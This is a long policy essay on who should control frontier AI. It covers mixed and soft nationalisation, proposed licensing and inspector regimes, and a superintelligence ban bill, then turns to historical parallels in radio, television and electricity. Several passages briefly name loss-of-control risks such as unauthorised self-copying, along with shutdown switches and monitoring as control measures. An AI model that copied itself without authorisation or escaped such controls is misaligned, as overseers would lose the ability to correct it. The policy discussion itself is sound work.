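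If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions adopt AI slowly, there is less reason to confine it. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might decide a war, but armies are also slow to adopt new technology. Horowitz writes that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and expected its planes to act as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is about to improve itself without human help. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

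*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) described even electricity and the internet as "normal" in this sense. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that people like that essay mainly because they want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI may change far more than the essay allows. The essay's appeal is not evidence for or against its argument. The real disagreement is about how much superintelligent AI could change, because a system much more capable than people might do the work of slow organisations itself instead of waiting for them to adapt.

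The argument from slow institutions is weaker against Leicht's fear of dangerous individuals. A hospital needs years to change its procedures, but a criminal with a capable model faces no such delay, so harm could arrive well before most of the benefits. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, including to people who would misuse them, so they do not want to rely only on safety training or on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They want better ways to monitor AI systems, stronger protection for likely targets such as critical infrastructure, and above all resilience, which limits the damage when those defences fail.

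However, resilience has to come from the same slow institutions, so even people who favour wide access have a reason to delay some releases. Anthropic did this with Mythos in Project Glasswing, in which companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined an effort to repair the software flaws the model had found. Everyone could still get the model eventually after such a delay. But a stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed, so the same reason for delay may return with every release.

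## The case for mixed control

If each stronger model gives officials a new reason to delay its release, a government may stop treating every release as a separate emergency and set up a permanent system. Supporters of mixed control think the public would get a version of each model with strong safeguards, vetted users would get a fuller one, and the state could intervene in the supply of both. Anthropic already sells Fable and Mythos in roughly this way, but the company chooses who gets Mythos. Under mixed control, the state would have a say in that choice.

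According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the leading companies' safety frameworks and the laws that set thresholds by training compute cover what developers must do as their models grow more capable, but contain little about who may have access to the new abilities. The paper proposes using the same thresholds and tests to decide which tier of access applies.

### Soft nationalisation

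The most detailed forecast of mixed control is called soft nationalisation. Its proponents agree with Aschenbrenner that the US government will want more control over frontier AI as the national security stakes rise, but they think a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic. The industry already has more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Google and Microsoft have integrated their AI laboratories into their other businesses, so a government could hardly afford to buy the companies whole, and taking only the laboratories would provoke a huge legal and political fight. Many officials also believe that private competition put the United States ahead. The proponents therefore expect full nationalisation only as a last resort, because they think the government can get nearly everything it wants through less drastic measures.

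They list thirteen groups of policy levers. The table shows six of them, with milder measures on the left.

| Area | Mild | Stronger | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Companies report key figures | Officials inspect laboratories and see models early | Government staff work permanently inside the company |
| Management | Officials advise the company's leaders | Officials sit on the board | The government approves or appoints executives |
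| Development | Companies report large training runs | Companies need approval for each large run | The government bans runs above a certain size |
| Customers | Companies name their main customers | The government approves important contracts | A state agency is the only distributor |
| Compute | Companies report the chips they hold | The government caps the compute for one project | The government owns the main data centres |
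| Ownership | The state buys a minority stake | The state holds a special share with a veto | The state buys the whole company |

Other measures include security clearances for researchers, classification of their work, and a switch that would let a federal agency shut a model down. A government would use a few of these at a time, choosing whichever a particular alarm seemed to require. In one hypothetical scenario, China and Saudi Arabia recruit hundreds of American researchers in 2027, and Washington restricts where key staff may travel and posts officials in the laboratories. In another, the government responds to intelligence about Chinese drone swarms in 2029 by taking board seats and strictly limiting the sharing of research. In a third, set in 2035, a biotech start-up accidentally discovers an AI technique that makes it easy to design extremely dangerous viruses. The government buys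 the company, bans everyone else from using the technique, and keeps the resulting products for its own use.

The 2035 scenario is a case of confinement, although it covers only one company and one technique. The customer levers affect public access most directly. A government could put inspectors in every laboratory and appoint half the executives without changing the public's access to chatbots, but a state agency that distributed all AI could quickly cut off that access.

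Soft nationalisation is hard to refute as a forecast because almost any government action short of ownership would seem to confirm it. One reader objected that most industries are heavily regulated but not called softly nationalised, and the proponents conceded that the term suits the milder levers badly. It is more useful to ask which levers a government has used and how forcefully. In the United States, for example, developers now give officials early access to new models, which Conner (2026) calls a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

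### Licences and inspectors

Most proposals for mixed control would put such arrangements into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation at the end of November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a rule that ties the pace of development to progress on safety.

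Under Anthropic's proposal, companies would have to assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally, as well as selling it. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside each company, an arrangement Amodei compares to bank supervision, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). Companies could not use a new frontier model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. The authorities could stop a company from training or using a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

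Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind, which is the best argument for requiring a waiting period by law. Amodei still opposes a pause, mainly because authoritarian states might then build the strongest AI first.

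*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal, borrows from the rules for nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on biosafety levels, which set the precautions laboratories must take with different microbes. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their buildings and models, but could not interfere with business decisions or content moderation.

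The framework also covers military AI, which the debate about public access tends to neglect. Systems for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use, as new weapons do. Contractors who knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties. Today, legal protections written for conventional military equipment can shield an AI company from liability even when it should have foreseen a failure.

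The framework takes only hazard scales, inspectors and penalties from the regulation of nuclear materials, pathogens and weapons. It sets no rule about who may use a finished model, so the comparison is not an argument for confinement, even though the public may not have most of those things. Biosafety levels are the closest match to mixed control, because ordinary hospital laboratories handle common bacteria while only a few specially built ones may work with the Ebola virus.

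Amodei has preferred to compare AI with aviation. Anthropic's framework, published in June 2026, would require models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such inspections would not confine AI, just as inspecting aircraft does not stop the public from flying. But Goel's *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma* reports that Amodei also suggested powerful AI could come to resemble nuclear materials and need much stricter oversight. Someone who supports the aviation model today could therefore favour something close to confinement in a few years without changing principles.

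Other proposals would require state permission earlier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected governments to require notice of large training runs at first, and later to require advance approval for each run, as they do for rocket launches and some risky biological experiments. Regulators would then decide separately whether the company could release the trained model. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a regulator that would issue three tiers of licence and prohibit abilities such as unauthorised self-copying.

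Refusing a developer a licence can restrict who uses a model, even though granting one does not. Suppose a regulator blocks the release of a model because it is too good at hacking, and the company keeps the weights. If intelligence agencies may still use the model, the refusal has in effect reserved it for the state. That depends on whether the regulator's decision also binds government users, which few of these proposals address.

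An AI bill has mixed prospects in Congress. A Senate draft from September 2026 would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for Democrats in the new Congress, and thinks an AI bill could probably find the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and President Trump prefers the voluntary accord he signed with the companies in September. He has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Control by informal pressure may therefore grow faster than control by statute.

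### Joint projects and scarce chips

Under licensing, several companies would go on building frontier models. Belfield also considers replacing their separate efforts with a single project. The United States, its allies and private companies would run it jointly and carry out the largest training runs at heavily guarded sites. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology giant or a single country. It would begin with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects later, which could take years or decades.

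A joint project would remove the race between its members, and guards would have fewer buildings to protect. But a thief would need to break in only once to get the world's best model, and no rival laboratory would know enough to spot the project's mistakes. The project would also have to overcome many of the obstacles that make a national Manhattan Project unrealistic, with several governments arguing over the terms. Belfield wants the benefits to be widely shared, but that could mean access to the models or only to products made with them.

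To make countries cooperate, Belfield suggests that only those whose AI rules pass an international check should be able to import the most advanced chips. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would do the checking. The chip supply is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the plan is much less attractive if developers find ways to build strong models with less compute, or with chips scattered over many sites.

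*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, combines non-proliferation with commercial use. They argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rival states would respond to a bid for dominance and could sabotage the project, first by hacking and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Alongside deterrence, they want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The United States would also compete by making more chips at home and using AI throughout its economy and armed forces.

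Ordinary customers could keep using AI under such a policy, since the controls are aimed at chips and stolen weights. But developers would have to stop openly releasing the weights of the most dangerous models. The deterrent is the weaker part of the strategy because it works only if each side can tell a forbidden project from an ordinary large data centre, and a mistake could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

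### A ceiling for everyone

Barrett (2026) reported in September, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* describes the banned systems as those that exceed the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. Companies working on advanced AI would have to stop until regulators had set safety requirements. The government could break up a company that violated the law, and its executives could go to prison for decades. Sanders intends to bring the bill back in January.

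A full ban would apply to the armed forces too. Breaking up companies and jailing executives would deter private developers but do little to deter a military laboratory. If the law let the Pentagon build what companies could not, it would create exclusive military control, the outcome that many supporters of a ban would like least. Under a full ban, everyone, including the military, would be barred from using AI above the ceiling, and the public could still use AI below it.

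It is also difficult to define which AI to restrict. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a pause on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that speeds up a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without an enforceable definition, Lorica is not sure what a ban would prohibit. Superintelligence is hard to define too, because AI already beats people at some tasks and fails at others, and somebody would have to decide when it had surpassed them at "most" tasks.

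### Who would hold the levers

Every version of mixed control gives someone the power to say no, and some fear that the largest companies will use that power against their competitors. Freedom Bunker quotes the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that rules designed for laboratories with large legal teams let those laboratories write the rules and "close the club behind them". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that the company asking for a slowdown is currently in the lead.

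Some evidence supports this suspicion. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's plan for regulation gives far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring a model's dangers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), a staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, describes "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep working with METR.

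Supporters of regulation reply that without it, companies set their own rules. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Anthropic's June framework would spare most start-ups, The Decoder reports, because it applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. California's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, so that companies could not choose their own. This is a better solution than the thresholds because it addresses who judges the companies. Start-ups exempt under the thresholds would still, once they grew, face standards that the largest companies had helped to write.

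The second fear is about the government officials who could switch AI off. Le Pogam complains that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling them. Anthropic's earlier draft bill was far more cautious about these officials. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under California's panel, a shutdown would take effect at once and the company could then go to court, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). Waiting for a judge protects companies from a vindictive official, but it could be too slow if a model were already attacking computers.

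Published criteria would restrain officials without slowing them down much. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the state may review dangerous models before release, but wants it to announce which abilities trigger a review and how long the review can last. Export rules for encryption worked this way for decades, with the government publishing the key lengths that required permission and keeping its assessment methods secret. Courts would provide another check, since a licensing law for AI models would probably face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that such a law could survive if carefully written.

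Temporary powers are harder to guard against because they often outlive the emergency that justified them. De Mooy worries that a review process the White House improvised will become the permanent system before the public has any part in designing it. California's panel would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removes a threat and to lift a shutdown order once the danger has passed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes oversight boards and sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it.

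A sunset clause makes those who want to keep a power argue for it again, but legislators can renew it out of habit or fear. They have a better excuse with AI than with most technologies, since there will usually be a newer and stronger model to worry about. Officials could lift every order on time, as the California panel wants, and still have a new one in force by the following month.

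## Radio and television

Of the technologies that people cite as proof that AI will reach everyone, radio came closest to staying with the armed forces. In April 1917 the US Navy took over the private radio stations it wanted and closed the rest. It tried hard to make this temporary control permanent, and Josephus Daniels, its civilian head, asked Congress to let the Navy run American radio in peacetime too.

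### The Navy's early claims

Radio began as wireless telegraphy, which sent messages in Morse code. On land it competed with telegraph wires, but a ship out of sight of the coast had no other way to contact the shore. Early transmitters spread their energy over such a wide range of frequencies that two nearby stations could make each other useless.

This interference gave the Navy its first reason to want control. In 1902 its Bureau of Equipment urged the government to regulate commercial stations before their owners became too entrenched to stop. According to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), companies had built, begun or sought sites for 75 such stations in the United States by late 1903. In 1904 the bureau's new chief, Rear Admiral George Converse, wanted a law to control or abolish private stations on the coast.

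The Navy's General Board, under Admiral George Dewey, disagreed. It wanted the Navy to run the government's coastal stations, but thought it unwise for a military branch to directly control an industry "of such growing commercial utility". A board that President Theodore Roosevelt appointed reached much the same conclusion in July 1904. The Navy would operate the government's coastal radio, and the Department of Commerce and Labor would supervise the companies.

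The U.S. Congress put private radio under a general law only in August 1912, four months after the *Titanic* sank. The act required anyone sending radio messages across state lines to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Private stations had to stay off most of the band from 600 to 1,600 metres, and amateurs could transmit only on wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which experts thought nearly worthless. In 1923 amateurs in Connecticut and France used these short waves to talk to each other across the Atlantic. Time's *QRX* later described the licensing scheme as a system of registry, since almost any citizen who applied could have a licence.

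The act also gave the President a much stronger power, written into every licence, to close a station or hand it to a government department "in time of war or public peril or disaster", as long as the owner received fair compensation. Five years later the Navy took over the industry without needing a new law.

### The seizure of 1917

The Navy began to control private stations while the United States was still neutral. When war broke out in Europe in August 1914, President Woodrow Wilson forbade stations to help either side, and the Navy sent censors to enforce the order. The American Marconi company, controlled by its British parent, denied that the government had this authority. In September its station at Siasconset, on Nantucket, forwarded a British cruiser's request for supplies without showing it to the censor. The Navy closed the station until the following January, as Howeth recounts,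 and a court dismissed the company's suit for lack of jurisdiction.

The Navy also took over two stations with links to Germany, at Tuckerton in New Jersey and Sayville on Long Island. An amateur, Charles Apgar, supplied the evidence against Sayville. According to *Tower in Babel*, Barnouw's history of American broadcasting, Apgar recorded the station's coded messages from his home and showed that they revealed the movements of neutral ships.

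The United States declared war on 6 April 1917, and Wilson signed *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) the same day. Under the order, the government took over the stations that the Navy needed, "to the exclusion of any other control or use", and the Navy could close all the others. The Navy took 59 commercial stations. *Amateur Radio Shut Down, 1917* (2017) records that amateurs had to stop receiving as well as transmitting, and take down their antennas. Ten days later the Navy ordered owners to dismantle every station outside government hands and threatened to confiscate the equipment of anyone who refused, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Failure of Owners to Comply With U. S. Order to Be Punished*. About 8,500 Americans then held licences to transmit. Hiram Percy Maxim, president of the American Radio Relay League, an amateur association, estimated that 125,000 had receivers.

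For more than a year, American civilians could not lawfully listen to the radio at home. They could still send messages through the Navy, which carried commercial traffic along with its own. The New York Herald's *Navy's Control of Radio a Big Factor in War* (1918) listed this service among the Navy's wartime duties.

Military control also sped up the technology. Before the war nobody could lawfully sell the best receiving tube, because Marconi and the telephone company AT&T held patents on different parts of it. The Navy told its contractors to use whatever inventions they needed and promised to protect them from patent claims. According to Barnouw, tubes that a glassblower had made one at a time soon came off production lines, and the Army placed a single order for 80,000. Naval officers could reasonably believe that they had made a quarrelsome industry productive, and many wanted to keep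 running it.

### Daniels asks for a permanent monopoly

Daniels had wanted control of radio before he gained it during the war. Late in 1916 Joshua Alexander, a Missouri Democrat who chaired the House committee on merchant shipping, introduced a bill to tighten the regulation of radio. Daniels asked Congress to go further by buying every commercial station within two years and licensing no new ones. Hearings began in January 1917, but the approach of war interrupted them.

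*Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), a letter dated 30 March, calls radio "a natural Government monopoly". Daniels reasoned that because radio energy travels in all directions, an area can carry only a limited number of messages and nobody can own a piece of the medium, so someone has to control all of it. He thought only the government could. The letter is marked "Do not send", and Daniels never sent it. A statement he prepared for Congress the same day, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress* (1917), argues that the power to seize stations when war breaks out "is not sufficient", because private stations had already endangered American neutrality.

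Under the plan, the Navy would have been the only operator of radio but not its only user. In the unsent letter, Daniels wrote that naval stations could serve commerce, as some already did. A shipping firm could still have sent a message by giving it to the Navy. Inventors and amateurs would have lost more, since they wanted to run transmitters themselves.

During the war, Daniels also had the Navy buy the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and most of American Marconi's coastal stations. The Navy persuaded the US Shipping Board to buy the radio sets aboard American merchant ships. By the armistice, Howeth writes, the government owned practically all the coastal stations. It still needed a law to stop Marconi from building new ones once the wartime powers lapsed.

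Alexander introduced a second bill, H.R. 13159, in November 1918, and his committee held hearings on five days between 12 and 19 December, according to the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918). Daniels testified that the bill would "secure for all time to the Navy Department the control of radio". When members asked whether that meant a monopoly, he agreed and said that radio had to be one, and that Congress could choose only whether the government or a company would hold it. Commander S. C. Hooper, who ran the Navy's radio division, described the choice the same way. The State Department approved of the bill as drafted. The Army accepted government ownership but did not want the Navy controlling its radio.

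John Griggs, American Marconi's president, opposed the bill, comparing the government to someone who arrives when a farmer's corn is ready to husk and claims the crop. Maxim had supported the earlier bill, to the surprise of other amateur groups, but now spoke against the Navy. He pointed out that its wartime success had depended on tens of thousands of amateurs, who were going home, and said the bill would keep more than 100,000 of the country's best minds out of the work they most wanted to do. William Greene, a Massachusetts congressman, said he had never heard that one person needed to "own all the air in order to breathe", and thought it strange to set up an autocracy after winning a war against one. According to the press report *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, the only witness for the bill on the last day was a student of electrophysics, who thought government ownership would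 treat inventors more fairly.

None of the opponents described broadcasting, now the best-known use of radio, and the Navy did not foresee it either. Barnouw finds that the opponents all sensed a future for radio but could not say what it was. Both sides were arguing about messages from one sender to one recipient, even though the inventor Lee de Forest had already broadcast concerts to New York amateurs in 1916.

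### Why the bill failed

On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to set the bill aside, and Congress never took it up again. Howeth stresses the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans, who favoured private industry, won both houses. The elections probably weakened Daniels, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the new members did not take their seats until March and Alexander still chaired the committee when it dropped his bill.

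Daniels had also offended the committee. George Edmonds, a Pennsylvania congressman, accused him of spending public money on stations after the committee had declined to approve a purchase, and of forcing a monopoly on the country. Marconi and its allies had organised well. Barnouw also points to a general reaction against military authority in the weeks after the armistice, which naval officers found hard to understand.

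In 1917 the Navy needed only the President's signature to seize the stations, because Congress had granted that power five years earlier. To keep them it needed a majority in Congress, which it could not win even with the support of the State Department and, people assumed, of Wilson. Whether emergency controls on AI become permanent therefore depends partly on whether existing law already permits a permanent version, as the export-control laws may.

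In July 1919 Wilson approved the return of the stations, and their owners got them back on 1 March 1920. Amateurs had resumed transmitting in autumn 1919. The Navy kept the coastal stations it had bought, and Congress let it carry private messages wherever no company offered adequate service.

### The Navy backs a company

Most naval officers gave up on a monopoly sooner than Daniels did. Rear Admiral William Bullard, the Navy's director of communications, told him early in 1919 that he did not support one. Bullard and Hooper worried that Britain, which dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, might come to dominate radio through Marconi.

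The immediate danger was that General Electric would sell its Alexanderson alternators to British Marconi. The alternator generated radio waves powerful and steady enough to cross an ocean reliably, and the Navy had used one in New Jersey to broadcast Wilson's Fourteen Points, his terms for peace, to Europe. Marconi now offered about $4 million for 24 of the machines and exclusive use of the technology. On 7 and 8 April 1919 Bullard and Hooper met General Electric's directors in New York and appealed to their patriotism, urging them to refuse. Bullard also said that the President was personally concerned. Howeth thinks Wilson probably had given instructions to that effect, but Barnouw finds no clear evidence of what Wilson said.

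The directors gave up the sale and were left with an expensive machine and no buyer. The Navy proposed that General Electric set up an American company to use it. Officers helped draft a charter under which the Navy would ask Congress to grant the company a monopoly of long-distance radio. Daniels hesitated to sign, partly because he still hoped for government ownership, and General Electric went ahead without him. It bought out the British shareholders in American Marconi and incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919.

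RCA's founding documents gave the government some of what it wanted without making it an owner. Every director had to be an American citizen, and foreigners could hold no more than a fifth of the voting stock. A naval officer could attend board meetings to present the government's views, and in January 1920 Wilson approved Bullard for the role. In today's terms this was a mild form of soft nationalisation, but it did not give the Navy much power. Within about two and a half years Owen Young, the General Electric lawyer who had created RCA, said he knew of no executive department that could speak with authority on radio.

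Young had planned a company that would send telegrams overseas. Amateurs came home from the war with new skills, and some brought vacuum tubes from military stores. In August 1920 the *Detroit News* broadcast music and election results to a few hundred people with home-made receivers. By the end of 1922 the United States had more than 500 broadcasting stations, almost all of them private. Under the 1918 bill, each would have needed the Navy's permission to transmit.

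### The controls that remained

The 1912 registry could not handle so many stations. In 1926 a federal court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce had no power to stop a Chicago station from using a wavelength he had not assigned to it. Other stations then moved to whichever frequencies they liked, and the interference that had worried the Navy returned on a much larger scale.

Congress responded with the *United States Radio Act of 1927*, which allowed companies to use radio channels but never to own them. A broadcaster received a licence for at most three years and had to waive in writing any claim to a frequency based on earlier use. A new Federal Radio Commission chose each station's frequency, power and hours, and could refuse an applicant who did not serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Companies in which foreigners held more than a fifth of the voting stock could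 not hold a licence, the same limit that RCA had adopted. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with today's Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also had authority over telephones and telegraphs.

Congress accepted Daniels's argument that radio needs a single authority to prevent interference, but it gave that authority to a civilian commission and left the stations in private hands. One person's use of an AI model does not interfere with another's, so an AI regulator would have to justify its licences by the dangers of the models instead.

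The President's emergency powers survived too. The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* now lets the President suspend the FCC's rules, close stations or give them to a government department after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government silenced the amateurs again, but commercial broadcasters kept their stations. In 1951 Congress extended the power to other transmitters that enemy bombers might use to navigate. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the powers sweeping and perhaps troubling, because a President can use them without asking Congress.

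### Britain's civilian monopoly

Most other countries accepted the kind of argument that Congress had rejected. Barnouw suggests that European governments, close to recent enemies, were more conscious of radio as a propaganda tool, and that war damage had made people more willing to accept publicly funded enterprises.

In Britain the Post Office ran the telegraphs, and a 1904 law required its licence for any wireless equipment, including receivers. In 1920 the Post Office stopped Marconi's experimental concerts from Chelmsford after complaints that they interfered with official communications. Two years later it licensed a single broadcaster, the British Broadcasting Company, which the radio manufacturers owned. On 1 January 1927 the BBC, a public corporation with a royal charter, replaced the company. After that, no private company could lawfully broadcast from British soil until commercial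 television began in 1955, and local commercial radio did not begin until 1973.

The armed forces did not run the BBC, and ministers did not edit its programmes, though the government could take it over in an emergency. Winston Churchill wanted to do this during the general strike of 1926, but the Cabinet declined. The BBC's monopoly restricted only who could broadcast. By 1939 about nine million British households, a majority, paid for a licence to listen.

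### Television in wartime

Private inventors and companies developed television. Philo Farnsworth transmitted an electronic picture in San Francisco in 1927. The BBC began regular broadcasts in November 1936, using equipment from the private firm EMI, and RCA showed its own system to the public at the New York World's Fair in 1939.

War interrupted television in Britain and the United States. The BBC switched off its television service on 1 September 1939 because enemy aircraft might have used the transmitter as a beacon and the engineers were needed for radar. The service did not resume until June 1946. In the United States, commercial television began in July 1941, but the following spring the government stopped factories from making sets for civilians. There were then fewer than 10,000 sets in the country. A handful of stations stayed on the air for a few hours a week.

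In 1944 the US Navy flew drones with television cameras against Japanese targets in the Pacific. After the war the Navy did not repeat its 1918 request for control of radio, and factories returned to making television sets for the public. The FCC stopped granting permits for new stations between 1948 and 1952 while it worked out how to keep them from interfering with one another. Anyone within range of an existing station could still buy a set and watch, and the number of American sets rose from about one million to more than 15 million during those years.

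For decades, only public broadcasters could run television in much of western Europe. France ended its state monopoly in 1982. A private channel began broadcasting to Sweden by satellite from London at the end of 1987, which the Swedish state could not easily prevent, and Sweden licensed a commercial channel a few years later. Austria kept its monopoly until the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1993 that it violated freedom of expression. Television had mass audiences in all these countries while the monopolies lasted.

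### South Africa's refusal

South Africa went much further and allowed no television service until 1976. In 1953 the apartheid government turned down an offer from the British film company Rank to start one. The state broadcaster, the SABC, already had a near-monopoly on radio, so ministers could have kept television in state hands as well.

The South African government opposed television because of its cost and its influence. A small country could not make enough programmes of its own and would have to import them, mostly in English, which Afrikaner nationalists saw as a threat to their language. Albert Hertzog, the minister responsible, also feared that foreign films would show races mixing and that advertisements would make Black South Africans dissatisfied. He said that television would come only over his dead body. The prime minister, Hendrik Verwoerd, compared it to atomic bombs and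 poison gas, which were also modern but not therefore desirable. A state monopoly over transmitters would not have relieved these fears, because they were about the content of the programmes.

The government was willing to use television abroad. Between 1958 and 1963, its information department made more than 200 films for foreign stations to improve the country's reputation.

The refusal weakened for several reasons. Neighbouring Rhodesia had started a television service in 1960. Prime Minister John Vorster removed Hertzog from his post in 1968. The next year South Africans were among the few people who could not watch the first moon landing live, which embarrassed even some supporters of the policy. In 1971 a government commission, most of whose members belonged to an Afrikaner secret society, recommended a service under "effective control". It reasoned that South Africans would eventually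 receive foreign programmes by satellite, and that censors could not check every video cassette entering the country. A domestic service would at least let the government choose what people watched first.

South Africa's television service opened nationwide on 5 January 1976 with one channel, half in English and half in Afrikaans. A subscription channel began in 1986, but its licence kept it from broadcasting news, and the country had no private free-to-air television until 1998. Refusing television entirely had become pointless because ministers could not police the technology, but state control continued after they allowed it.

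The fear behind the refusal differs from the fears of war and dangerous individuals that Aschenbrenner and Leicht describe. A government worried mainly about what chatbots tell its citizens would have a reason to control even weak models, and safeguards against hacking or pathogens would not address that worry.

### Who transmits and who listens

| Case | Who ran the transmitters | What the public could do |
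|---|---|---|
| United States, 1917 to 1919 | The Navy | Send messages through the Navy, but not own a working receiver |
| Daniels's proposal, 1918 | The Navy, in peacetime too | Send messages through the Navy, and experiment with its approval |
| British broadcasting, 1927 to 1955 | A public corporation | Listen or watch, after paying for a licence |
| American broadcasting since 1927 | Mostly private companies with short licences | Listen or watch freely |
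| South African television before 1976 | Nobody | Nothing |

In wartime, the US Navy controlled radio and decided who could use it. Under Britain's state monopoly, a civilian body chose the programmes, and almost every household received them. Under American licensing, companies chose the programmes but risked losing their frequencies if they displeased the regulator.

Governments could monopolize or license broadcasting and still allow mass audiences because transmitters are much easier to find than receivers. A government could control a few hundred stations and ignore millions of sets. A state could control AI services in the same way while the weights stay on a company's servers, by owning the servers or licensing the company and still letting everyone send requests. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company, which is closer to operating a private station.

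## Electricity, computers and the internet

Governments licensed broadcasters partly because stations can drown each other out. Power companies don't have that problem, but two companies that string wires down the same street spend far more than one would to serve the same houses. Economists call such a business a natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. This gave states a reason to control electricity that had nothing to do with war.

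### Companies, towns and states

Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882 and sold electric light to nearby offices and shops. Private investors built many of the early systems and towns built others. Bradford opened Britain's first municipal power station in 1889. By the early 1920s American towns owned about 3,000 systems, many in places too small to attract investors.

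American electric companies at first competed to serve the same streets. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran the Edison company in Chicago, proposed that states set electricity prices and give each company an exclusive territory in return. He preferred a state regulator to competition or a takeover by the city. New York and Wisconsin created such regulators in 1907, and most other states followed. A regulated utility had to supply anyone in its territory who would pay the approved price. States limited who could sell electricity in order to make it available to everyone, rather than to confine its use.

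Even with regulation, only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity in the mid-1930s, because a company might have to build miles of line to reach a few rural customers. The federal government then began making low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives, which built their own lines, and within about 20 years nearly every farm was connected.

France and Britain went as far as making electricity a state monopoly. In April 1946 France merged more than a thousand companies into Électricité de France. The wartime Resistance had promised to return the country's sources of energy to the nation, and the government wanted to build large dams quickly. In April 1948 Britain took over more than 500 local suppliers, many of which already belonged to town councils. Neighbouring districts often used different voltages, so an appliance bought in one town might not work in the next. In both countries,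 households could still buy as much electricity as they could afford.

### Muscle Shoals

One of the largest American power projects began as a weapons programme. Explosives need nitrates, which the United States imported from Chile, and in the First World War German submarines threatened the shipments. Germany made its own nitrates by a process that the Americans could not obtain. According to Kim's newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the United States chose a different process, which used enormous amounts of electricity. President Wilson ordered a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama.

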